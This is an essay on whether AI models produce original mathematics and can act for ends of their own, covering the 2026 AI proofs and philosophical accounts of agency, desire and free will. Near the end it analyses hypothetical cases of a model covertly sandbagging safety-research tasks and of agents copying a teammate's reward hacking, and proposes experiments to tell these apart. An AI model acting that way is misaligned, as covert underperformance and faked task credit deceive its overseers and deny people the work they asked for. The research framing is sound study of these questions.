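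Language models make mistakes, as people do, and this matters because Gödel's theorem limits a machine that states only what follows from its axioms. A language model computes by fixed rules, but its claims about mathematics needn't be the output of any consistent system, because it guesses, contradicts itself and changes its answer. Turing told the London Mathematical Society in 1947 that a machine "expected to be infallible" can't also be intelligent. Mathematical work with language models in 2026 has mostly followed this principle, with a fallible model proposing arguments and a proof checker such as Lean rejecting the bad ones. Lean's logic has a Gödel sentence of its own, but none of the problems that models solved that autumn depended on it.

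### Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, Dias and Lima (2026) describe one of those problems, 3-SAT, as a puzzle about n switches and some rules for setting them, each involving at most three switches. One rule might require that switch 4 is on or switch 7 is off. The problem is to determine whether any setting obeys all the rules. There are 2ⁿ settings to try, or about 10³⁰ for a hundred switches. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that no method is fundamentally better than trying them all, so the time must still grow like 2^(δn) for some fixed δ greater than zero. Hundreds of papers assumed this hypothesis.

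It is false. An OpenAI model refuted it on 16 October 2026. According to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of a different refutation on the same day, with no human input. Anthropic published it as *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* and named Claude as the author. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, report, both algorithms count the settings that obey every rule in time

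2^O(n log log n / √log n)

where the O allows for a constant factor. As n grows, the exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of n, and the hypothesis said that this couldn't happen.

Dias and Lima explain one of OpenAI's methods with three switches and two rules, "1 or 2" and "2 or 3". Five of the eight settings satisfy both. We can't count the settings for each rule separately and multiply, because the rules share switch 2. So the method replaces switch 2 in the second rule with a blend, (1 − T) times switch 2 plus T times switch 3. The count then becomes 5 − 2T. When T is 1, the second rule contains only switch 3, and the puzzle splits into a piece with three good settings and a piece with one, which gives 3 × 1 = 3. The slope is −2, so going back from T = 1 to T = 0 raises the count from 3 to 5, the answer to the original puzzle. In a big puzzle the pieces are much smaller than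 the whole, which saves work. But calculating the slopes also takes time, and most of the ingenuity goes into reducing that time.

Many of the ideas were old. Dias and Lima trace counting with polynomials back to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, and the step that breaks a puzzle with many rules into puzzles with few is a standard technique. The new parts were the way of rewiring the rules and the discovery that these ideas together were enough. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models reached the result on the same day, which suggests that it was within reach of the existing literature. It is still original, just as calculus was original to both Newton and Leibniz.

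Judging the idea by its usefulness would also be a mistake. Dias and Lima calculate that if the hidden constant in OpenAI's general bound were 3, the bound would beat trying every setting only for puzzles with more than about 10¹²⁶ variables, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) lowers the estimate for Anthropic's method to a number of variables that is more than two billion digits long. Even the theory changes less than one might expect, because Brunner and colleagues show that many results that assumed the hypothesis still hold, with slightly weaker bounds, under an older conjecture from 1990.

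People chose this problem, having posed it 27 years earlier and made it famous. Lean provided only part of the check on the proof. The computer scientist Stefan Szeider reminded readers that people still had to confirm that the statement proved in Lean says the same thing as the paper. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams, a well-known doubter of the hypothesis, are helping to organise a review. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that they asked OpenAI for all its raw data. Impagliazzo explained in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that he was missing the thinking behind the solution. A person who solves a problem shares that thinking too, and he considers it often more valuable than the solution itself.

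### The Riemann hypothesis

The division of labour was different in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November. Alpöge chose the problem and worked on it with Claude for about six weeks. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he pointed Claude towards certain lines of attack, and Claude proposed and developed the arguments. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes a newspaper report in which the mathematician Steven Strogatz compared Alpöge and Claude to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse.

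The comparison credits Alpöge fairly but probably gives the horse too little credit. Alpöge says Claude outpaced him towards the end, and IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that it made technical advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. He can't have supplied steps he didn't understand, so they came either from the literature or from the model. If they had been in the literature, somebody would probably have used them.

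It is harder to say what was new in them. A month and a half earlier, OpenAI had announced a proof of the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, found it full of things that people had toyed with but never put together. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, he said that, at first glance, the proof of the full hypothesis takes a completely different approach. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* recalls that the mathematician Terence Tao said in March that a proof would almost certainly need either a new kind of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked. If he was right, the proof contains one or the other, but nobody can yet point to it. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, and Alpöge doesn't understand all of it either. Brian Conrad of Stanford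 called it outrageous to publish a proof in that state.

Lean also checked this proof, as did several independent checkers, and the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library confirmed it within a day. In Gamburd's terms, mathematicians have a certificate that the hypothesis is true but not yet a demonstration of why. Alessandro Masullo may also have proved it without AI. He had worked on the problem for almost twelve years and released a 900-page draft proof on the same day as Alpöge. Conrad considers the draft credible and says it takes an entirely different approach.

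### When nobody supplied the mathematics

An earlier result better shows what a model can do without a mathematician. According to Anthropic, in August 2026 Jarred Sumner, a staff member who isn't a mathematician, asked a research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and refereed one another's work. They didn't prove the hypothesis but found a new lower bound concerning the zeta function, which the hypothesis is about.

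Sumner's later messages were mostly encouragement, such as "keep going", so he can't have been the source of the idea. Claude also did much of the judging. Anthropic says Claude had copies of itself look for counterexamples, re-prove the result from scratch and search 54 papers to check that nobody had found it before. Claude offered to write the result up and advised having a human number theorist check it, which two of Anthropic's mathematicians then did. A person chose the problem, but Claude recognised that a result it hadn't been asked for was new and worth reporting.

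The encouragement seems to have helped Claude overcome its initial doubt that it could make progress. People have the same doubt about famous problems, which may explain some of the models' successes. In May OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved a conjecture about how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, a question Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI as saying that the model hadn't invented anything fundamentally new. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thought that believing the conjecture was true had probably held people back. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that he expects models to keep finding easy solutions to supposedly hard problems, because a problem's reputation puts people off.

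If that is most of what happened, the models deserve more credit for persistence than for imagination, but it can't be the whole story. Generations of mathematicians worked on the Riemann hypothesis because of its reputation, and nearly all of them thought it was true. People who believed Valiant's conjecture also wanted to prove it. The conjecture is that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the *permanent*, a quantity computed from a square table of numbers, in a number of steps that grows moderately with the size of the table. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that an internal Claude model proved it in November 2026, and that Lean accepted the proof before any human mathematician had checked it.

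### Research without a proof checker

Most research fields have no proof checker like Lean to reject bad ideas, and the evidence of originality in them is much weaker. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 100 research proposals in response to each of 30 recent papers on machine learning. A second model compared every proposal with the most similar earlier papers and with the most similar papers published after Claude's training ended, which Claude couldn't have read. In 407 of the 3,000 proposals, or about one in seven, at least one contribution appeared in the later papers and none appeared in the earlier ones.

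That is a real but modest sign of originality, in Boden's sense of ideas new to the one who has them. The model was given the paper, and everyone in the field can see a paper's obvious next steps. Some of the researchers may even have got their ideas from a language model. The comparison also covered only the eight nearest earlier papers, so an idea that counted as new may have appeared in another one.

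In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (2026), a research group that studies trends in AI, gave six recent models tasks from its own work. No model met the group's standard for its staff on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which models judging research questions similarly favoured machine-written ones that experts had rated lower.

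These findings come from very different work than the autumn's mathematics, which may be why the two seem hard to reconcile. A model can find out that its idea for proving the Riemann hypothesis fails, as Claude did 650 times. It may get no such correction on a bad idea for a research project, and its own judgement won't help much if it favours machine-written ideas over better ones. The mathematical results also came from unreleased models working for days or weeks, often with many copies at once. Lean can check whether a proof is valid but not whether a theorem is interesting, so the difference may lie less in having ideas than in telling good ones from bad.

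### Originality and thinking for oneself

A student can think for herself without being original. The student who finds the gap in line six uses a very old idea, but she is thinking for herself because she sees the gap instead of taking someone's word for it. Kant asked people to judge by their own reason, which does not require their ideas to be new.

A process can also produce something original without thinking. Natural selection produced the eye by keeping whichever random variations worked. A sceptic can say that a model with a proof checker works the same way, with the model producing guesses and Lean keeping the ones that happen to be right. But if each of the 100 steps in a proof has only two plausible continuations, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible routes, far too many for any company to search blindly. Something in the model must have favoured promising routes long before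 Lean could confirm them, and in a mathematician we would call that a good part of insight. Searle would still deny that the model understood the theorem, and Lee would still point out that people had set the standard of proof.

The results refute Lovelace's objection as a claim about what machines can produce. Nobody knew how to order a computer to disprove the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Her defenders can reply that people supplied the training text and the training method, and that everything else followed from those. But that argument also makes Turing's worry about people unanswerable, because everyone's ideas followed from something.

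Whether the ideas were the model's own in any stronger sense depends on facts that researchers could find out. The raw records that Impagliazzo and colleagues asked for might show whether the model singled out the decisive idea before it worked or only noticed it afterwards. Such records would also help researchers assess accusations of borrowing. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports rumours among mathematicians about the origins of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, all of which the company denied. More ambitiously, researchers could train a model only on texts written before 1931, so that it could not have read Gödel's theorem, and see whether it could discover the theorem itself.

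None of this would tell us whether a model can find a question worth asking, because people had posed the Riemann hypothesis, the Exponential Time Hypothesis and Valiant's conjecture decades or more before a model settled them. To test this, researchers could let models choose their own problems, seal the lists for five years, and then count how many of the questions mathematicians had come to care about.

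## Whether a machine can act for ends of its own

Choosing a question takes more than the skill to answer it, because the chooser has to value some answers more than others. Sumner chose the aim when he told Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis. In the proof case, the program may have been pursuing its developers' aim when it pointed out the gap, or it may not have been pursuing any aim. A machine with ends of its own would at least have to be an agent, and philosophers disagree about how much agency requires.

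### What it takes to be an agent

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, requires very little for agency, and describes current AI systems as a new form of agency without human-like intelligence. On this view, the program's warning can be an action even if nothing in the program understands algebra. Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, replies that AI researchers use the word "agent" too loosely, and would apply it only when something can be "up to" the system. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2026) defines agency as the capacity to act upon the world and upon or with other agents. This definition is sensible but loose, because it leaves open what counts as acting, and a glacier also changes the world around it.

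In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) looks for the least demanding condition for agency that excludes things like glaciers. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory, which says that a bird acts when it has learned to peck at red pellets because something in its visual system indicates them. A thermostat fails this test because its makers built in its response to cold. But AlexNet, a network from 2012 that learned to sort images into 1,000 categories, passes, although it pursues no goal. Butlin therefore adds that an agent must be sensitive to *instrumental value*, which means learning to do things because of what they make possible later. AlexNet can't learn this, since its label for one image has no effect on which image comes next.

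Programs trained by reinforcement learning can. Suppose a game offers a coin worth 1 point, which ends the game, or a key worth nothing, which opens a chest worth 10. For each move, the program stores an estimate of the points it can expect from then on. After making a move, it shifts that estimate towards

R + γQ

where R is the points it has just received, Q is its estimate for the best move now available, and γ is a number that makes later points count for less. Let γ be 0.9, let every estimate start at 0, and let the program move halfway to the target each time. In the first game, it happens to take the key, whose estimate stays at 0 because nothing good has followed yet. It then opens the chest, and that estimate rises to 5. If it takes the key again in the second game, the target is 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the key's estimate rises to 2.25. The coin's estimate can never exceed 1. The program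 now prefers the key, which has never earned it a point, because of what the key leads to.

Pretraining a language model is more like training AlexNet, because the network's guess doesn't change the text that follows. Post-training with rewards differs because an early token in a reply can matter for what it allows later. *The Agency in Language Agents*, a later paper by Butlin, applies the test to several systems, and the university course slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* summarise the results. A chatbot without post-training is a borderline case. A chatbot trained on human feedback passes with reservations, and an agent that records what worked and criticises its own attempts clearly passes.

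*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) sets a much higher standard for autonomous agency, which language models don't meet because they are not the product of their own activity. A bacterium continually rebuilds the membrane and machinery that keep it alive, but answering questions doesn't build or maintain a model's weights. This difference may well explain how goals first appeared in nature, but a further argument is needed to show that goals can't arise any other way.

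Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, doubts that a single condition can cover everything people mean by "agency", and proposes five dimensions of it. One system may rank higher than another on some dimensions and lower on others.

| Dimension | Low level | High level |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Ascribing goals helps us predict what it does | It weighs the value of possible outcomes before acting |
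| Autonomy | It starts its own activity | It learns, and develops goals its designer did not intend |
| Efficacy | It affects an environment, but with human help or supervision | It acts on the physical world unaided |
| Planning | It has learned some means to later rewards | It makes coherent plans over long periods |
| Acting for reasons | It has states that work like beliefs | It can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them |

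Dung's notion of autonomy matches the engineers' at its lowest level and comes close to Kant's only at its high level. It still falls short of Kant's there, because Dung counts cats as highly autonomous, and a cat that acquires a taste for tuna gains a new goal without having judged it.

Millière and Buckner conclude from Dung's dimensions that systems built on language models are more like passive tools than actors that take initiative. That is fair to a chatbot that can only return text, but it understates agents that work for days, run code and use websites. These agents can plan, and they have considerable efficacy, at least in the digital world. Freire and colleagues suggest calling them agentic tools, meaning systems that pursue goals with some independence while people still determine their objectives through how they design and use them. The name suits most present systems, but it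 leaves open whether an agentic tool could become something more.

### Goals and desires

Butlin accepts that some AI agents represent their goals, but denies that representing a goal is the same as desiring it. He uses the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who is in a state that, together with his beliefs, makes him turn on every radio he finds. Radioman doesn't want to hear music or news, and sees nothing good about a radio being on. He has a goal in the sense that he reliably brings something about, but the goal is unconnected to anything else he cares about and gives him no reason to turn on a radio.

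According to the course slides, Butlin sets two conditions for a state to be a desire, and Radioman's state seems to meet neither. First, the system must use the goal in practical reasoning, a process that counts as going wrong if it picks actions that don't serve the goal. Second, the system must have acquired the goal in a way that tends to make its goals fit together. People's desires meet the second condition because frustration leads us to give some up, and we endorse some on reflection and suppress others.

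Smallville, a 2023 experiment, simulated a town of 25 characters, each run by a language model with stored memories and a list of goals. One character, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited others, collected suggestions and coordinated the event. Butlin considers these characters agents but thinks they probably lack desires. Their designers fixed their goals, and although the software regularly prompted the model to draw lessons from a character's memories, it never prompted the model to reassess the goals. Nothing in the design would have led the host to reconsider the goal of holding a party if the guests had all been miserable.

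Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, think such agents can have desires on most leading theories. One theory, for example, requires sentences in an inner language that cause behaviour in the right way, and these agents' stored goals are sentences in English. They argue that anyone who wants to add further conditions must justify them. Butlin has justified one, because the Radioman case makes it plausible that a goal with no connection to anything else isn't a desire. He hasn't shown that the connections must come from a particular history, since an agent that started out with a coherent set of goals and weighed them against one another would be very unlike Radioman.

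### List's three conditions

Christian List, a philosopher in Munich, asks a question that sounds harder, whether an AI system could have free will. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, means the ordinary capacity that a judge has in mind when distinguishing a planned crime from harm done by a sleepwalker. It has three conditions:

1. **Intentional agency.** The system pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
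2. **Alternative possibilities.** There is more than one thing it could do.
3. **Causal control.** Its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does. If you raise your arm to vote yes, you wouldn't have raised it without that intention, and you would have raised it with the same intention in similar circumstances.

The second condition seems to exclude any program whose exact state fixes its next one. List answers that a system can be deterministic in detail and still have open possibilities at the level where we describe it as an agent. Suppose a machine's exact state 1 always leads to state 3, and state 2 always leads to state 4. States 1 and 2 are both ways of considering whether to object to a proof, state 3 is objecting, and state 4 is keeping quiet. Each exact state allows only one next state, but a machine described only as considering whether to object may do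 either, and we describe it as an agent when we say that it considers or objects.

The same reasoning applies to a coin. The description "someone has tossed it" leaves both heads and tails open, even if the exact force of the toss doesn't. List can reply that coins fail the other two conditions. An opponent of compatibilism will still say that what the machine does depends on whether it was in state 1 or state 2, which wasn't up to the machine. Kant would agree, since he thought a turnspit moved by inner causes is no freer than one moved by outer causes. List replies that if freedom required control over everything that led to an action, no person would have it and no judge could use the idea.

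Free will in this sense doesn't require unpredictability. List dislikes alcohol, so friends can predict what he will order in a restaurant, but the order is still his choice. Free will doesn't require constant initiative either. List compares a system that acts only when prompted to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for part of the year.

List thinks we should say a system makes choices only if this explains its behaviour clearly better than any description that leaves choices out. His conditions give the following results for three machines.

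| | Thermostat | Chess program | AI agent in the proof case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional agency | No. Its wiring explains everything it does | No, according to List, because a rule that gives one move for each position would do as well | Probably, if its goals explain its behaviour across many tasks |
| Alternative possibilities | None that we need to assume | The legal moves, but only if it is an agent | It could object, polish the wording or ask a question |
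| Causal control | No | Only if its goal explains its moves better than the algorithm does | Yes, if changing its goals changes its reply |

List's verdict on the chess program is doubtful. There are more than 10⁴⁰ legal positions, so nobody could write out the rule he has in mind, and a person facing a strong program can predict it only by assuming that it wants to win. List notes in passing that if we need the program's objective to state the rule, we haven't eliminated the choice. By his own standard, then, a strong chess program seems to have a narrow kind of free will. He could accept this, since he allows that free will comes in degrees, but it shows how weak his conditions are.

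Researchers can test the entry for causal control in the last column. Experiments that alter a model's inner states already show that some of those states affect its answers, and a similar experiment could alter a goal. List doesn't say whether any current system meets all three conditions. He reports that Frank Martela went further in 2025, arguing that agents built on language models already have "functional" free will, as opposed to the physical kind. List dislikes the distinction because it makes functional free will sound second-rate, when on his account free will exists only at the level of agents.

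If List's conditions are right, Martela's claim is plausible for agents whose goals actually explain long stretches of their work. But the claim is weaker than it sounds, because List thinks great apes meet the conditions too, and he separates free will from both consciousness and moral responsibility. An agent could meet all three conditions while very flexibly pursuing a goal that it never considered and couldn't give up.

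### Making up one's mind

Rousse (2026) argues in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness* that people can usually find out what they believe by looking at the world rather than at themselves. Someone who wants to know whether she believes the food truck is closed looks at the truck. A man who learns from his own behaviour that he has a prejudice is observing himself as a stranger might, and he may reject the belief he finds. According to Rousse, making up your own mind requires a single standpoint from which you weigh the evidence, commit yourself, and answer for the result. The same holds for some desires. Wanting to learn the drums depends on thinking it worthwhile, whereas being thirsty doesn't depend on such a judgment.

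Rousse lists four requirements for a machine. It would have to keep its earlier claims as commitments, notice when they conflict with each other or with new evidence, care about getting things right, and revise a claim because it turned out to be wrong. Rousse thinks current language models clearly fail to meet these requirements. They often give way when a user challenges a correct answer, and post-training encourages this by rewarding deference. When a model writes that it was mistaken, Rousse thinks it is producing a suitable next remark rather than withdrawing a belief.

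The complaint about deference is partly a matter of degree. In the proof case, the program contradicts both the user and its instructions, and if it held its ground until somebody gave a good reason, deference would no longer count against it. Rousse would still want it to remember its verdict tomorrow and to learn from its mistakes while in use. But these seem to be requirements for being answerable over time. A man who can't form new memories can still make up his mind about a proof in front of him, even though he'll soon forget his verdict.

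The demand for a single standpoint is harder to meet. Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that pursuing goals isn't enough for agency unless the goals have some unity. *Position* (2025), which warns against treating language model agents as normal agents, adds that they are stateless underneath their tools and memory, partly random, and sensitive to small changes in wording. It is also unclear what the agent would be. One set of weights may run thousands of conversations at once, each with a somewhat different character. The PhilPeople abstract of a paper Butlin co-wrote lists three candidates for the mind, if there is one: a single running conversation, a character within it, or a character that belongs to the model as a whole. If the same program objects to line six in one conversation and approves it in another,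 the character that belongs to the whole model has no settled view of the proof, though each conversation might.

### Goals that somebody installed

Even if a program had a single standpoint and a coherent set of goals, a critic could object that its developers put the goals there. But developers don't write goals directly into a network. They choose a measure of success, and the system may come to pursue something they never intended. *Two notions of a goal*, a forum post, distinguishes the state an agent pursues from the measure of success that led it to pursue that state. For example, someone may want an ice cream because ice cream has been rewarding, without wanting the reward signal in the brain.

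That weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, since an unintended goal can also come entirely from outside. Two arguments from the debate about human free will put the worry more precisely. In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), Alfred Mele imagines a goddess, Diana, in a universe where every event follows from earlier ones. She assembles a fertilised egg, atom by atom, because she has worked out that it will become a man named Ernie who, thirty years later, will do a particular thing that she wants done. Ernie grows up sane, thoughtful and self-controlled, and does it after careful deliberation. The argument is:

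1. Ernie doesn't act freely, because Diana designed him to do this.
2. In a deterministic universe, there is no important difference between Ernie's origin and anybody else's.
3. So nobody in such a universe acts freely.

Derk Pereboom reaches a similar conclusion in *Living Without Free Will* (2001), using four versions of a murder by a man named Plum. In the first, neuroscientists produce Plum's reasoning from moment to moment by remote control. In the second, they program him at the start of his life. In the third, his community trains him to be selfish when he is too young to resist. In the fourth, he is an ordinary person in a deterministic world. In every version, Plum reasons his way to the murder and wants to commit it. Pereboom argues that Plum isn't responsible in the first case, and that no difference between one case and the next is big enough to make him responsible.

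A language model falls somewhere between Plum's second and third cases. But if those cases show that its goals aren't its own, the fourth shows the same about ours. Natural selection gave us hunger and a fear of heights, and our parents and teachers gave us much of the rest. A critic who uses these arguments against machines must also apply them to people. Someone who thinks people do act freely can instead start from the fourth case and conclude that Plum is also free in the third and perhaps the second.

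The remaining difference is that Diana and AI developers have plans and evolution did not. According to the course slides, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hold that something has no mental states if another being's beliefs and desires about its behaviour explain everything it does. This rules out a marionette, because the puppeteer's wish to move its arm explains each movement. No designer had any beliefs about most of a language agent's particular outputs, so the condition does not rule out language agents. Developers' plans therefore explain much less of what their creations do than Diana's plan does. A plan also need not prevent someone from having ends of their own, since a daughter who becomes a doctor because her parents always meant her to may love medicine for its own sake.

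The ability to revise a goal doesn't answer Mele, because Ernie can reconsider his goals as well as anyone. So it doesn't help to object, as many people would, that she could give medicine up whereas a machine is stuck with its goal. A goal can also be yours even if you couldn't revise it in practice. List discusses Martin Luther, who, when asked to renounce his criticism of the Church, supposedly said that he could do no other. List thinks Luther could have renounced it, but only by abandoning his values. Nobody thinks that his refusal made those values any less his.

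Being able to change a goal isn't enough either, since an AI agent that keeps its goals in a text file could overwrite the file by accident. The doctor and Luther differ from Radioman because their goals are open to reasons. The doctor would reconsider if she found that she was harming her patients, and Luther said he would recant if convinced by scripture or plain reason. This is a difference between kinds of installed goal, and nothing about it implies that only living things can have goals that are open to reasons. If a model revises its goals, a company can retrain it to restore the old ones, which parents can't do to a grown daughter. That makes a machine's goals less secure, but it doesn't show that they were never its own.

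### Telling an end from a habit or a role

To find out whether a particular model has ends of its own, researchers would have to study what it does and how it works inside. Suppose they gave a model two matched sets of coding tasks, and described one as research on making AI safe and the other as research on making it more capable. If the model did worse on the first set without saying so, and wrote in its notes that it had ethical doubts about some of the tasks, such as teaching other models to evade monitoring, it would appear to be pursuing an end that nobody had assigned.

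One possible explanation is that the model had an end of its own, such as not contributing to harm, and deliberately worked badly to serve it. That would be a strange choice, because an open refusal would have served the same end more honestly. Kant's clergyman, for example, resigns when he can no longer teach the creed in good conscience, rather than staying on and preaching badly.

The poor work could also be a side effect of training. Perhaps training had discouraged refusals, and the doubts showed up as poor work instead. But that wouldn't by itself prove that the model had no end of its own, just as a doctor's upbringing doesn't prove that she has none. Training competes with the first explanation only if it produced a mere habit, such as giving up sooner when certain words appear.

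Or the model could be imitating people. Human writing includes many employees who deliberately work slowly on tasks they disapprove of, and a text about safety research might lead the model to reproduce that pattern. The model could also be playing a role. Stories about AI that secretly resists its makers are common, and it might be continuing one with itself as the main character. Even a role can have practical effects, since the work would be worse whatever the model was doing.

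Researchers could test these explanations against each other. If the model was trying to avoid harm, its performance should depend on the task's consequences, however the task is described. If it was following a habit tied to words, its performance should depend on the wording. Researchers could check this by describing a harmful task in neutral language and a harmless one in the vocabulary of safety research. They could also give the model good evidence that its doubts were mistaken, which should close the gap if it was acting on those doubts. Letting it refuse without penalty should make sabotage pointless. To test for role-play, they could train a copy without stories about rebellious machines, or look inside the network for states that are active when it writes fiction. If the model has a real end, it should also find another way to achieve it when researchers block the first.

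### Cheating learned from a teammate

Agents that work in groups raise a similar question. Reward hacking means getting credit for a task without achieving its purpose, as a pupil might by altering the answer key. Suppose agents that rarely did this alone began to do it after seeing a teammate cheat.

The agents may have wanted high scores all along and only been waiting for a chance to cheat, or they may have been imitating their teammate. To test this, researchers could let some agents see the teammate get away with the cheat and let others see it fail. Failure should put off an agent that cheats to get a high score, because a cheat that doesn't work won't raise its score. If the agents copied the failed cheat almost as readily, that would suggest imitation, since they would seem to have picked up the idea more from the example than from its success.

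If the habit also carried over to new tasks, the agents would be doing more than copying a particular trick. They might have inferred what kind of job this was and what people expected of them, or adopted the role of an agent that cuts corners. People are open to the same influence. If someone falsifies his expenses because his colleagues do, we might say that he has let them choose his ends, which is close to what Kant meant by minority, but we don't usually say that he has no ends.

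Another control would help separate imitation from a wish to score well. Researchers could have a teammate do something conspicuous and useless, such as starting every file name with q. If agents copied this as readily as they copied the cheating, imitation would probably explain most of the cheating too. If they copied only what raised their scores, they would be choosing means to an end. Researchers could then let honest work score just as well with less effort. Agents that cared about the score should return to honest work, while agents that had adopted the role of a cheat might keep cheating.
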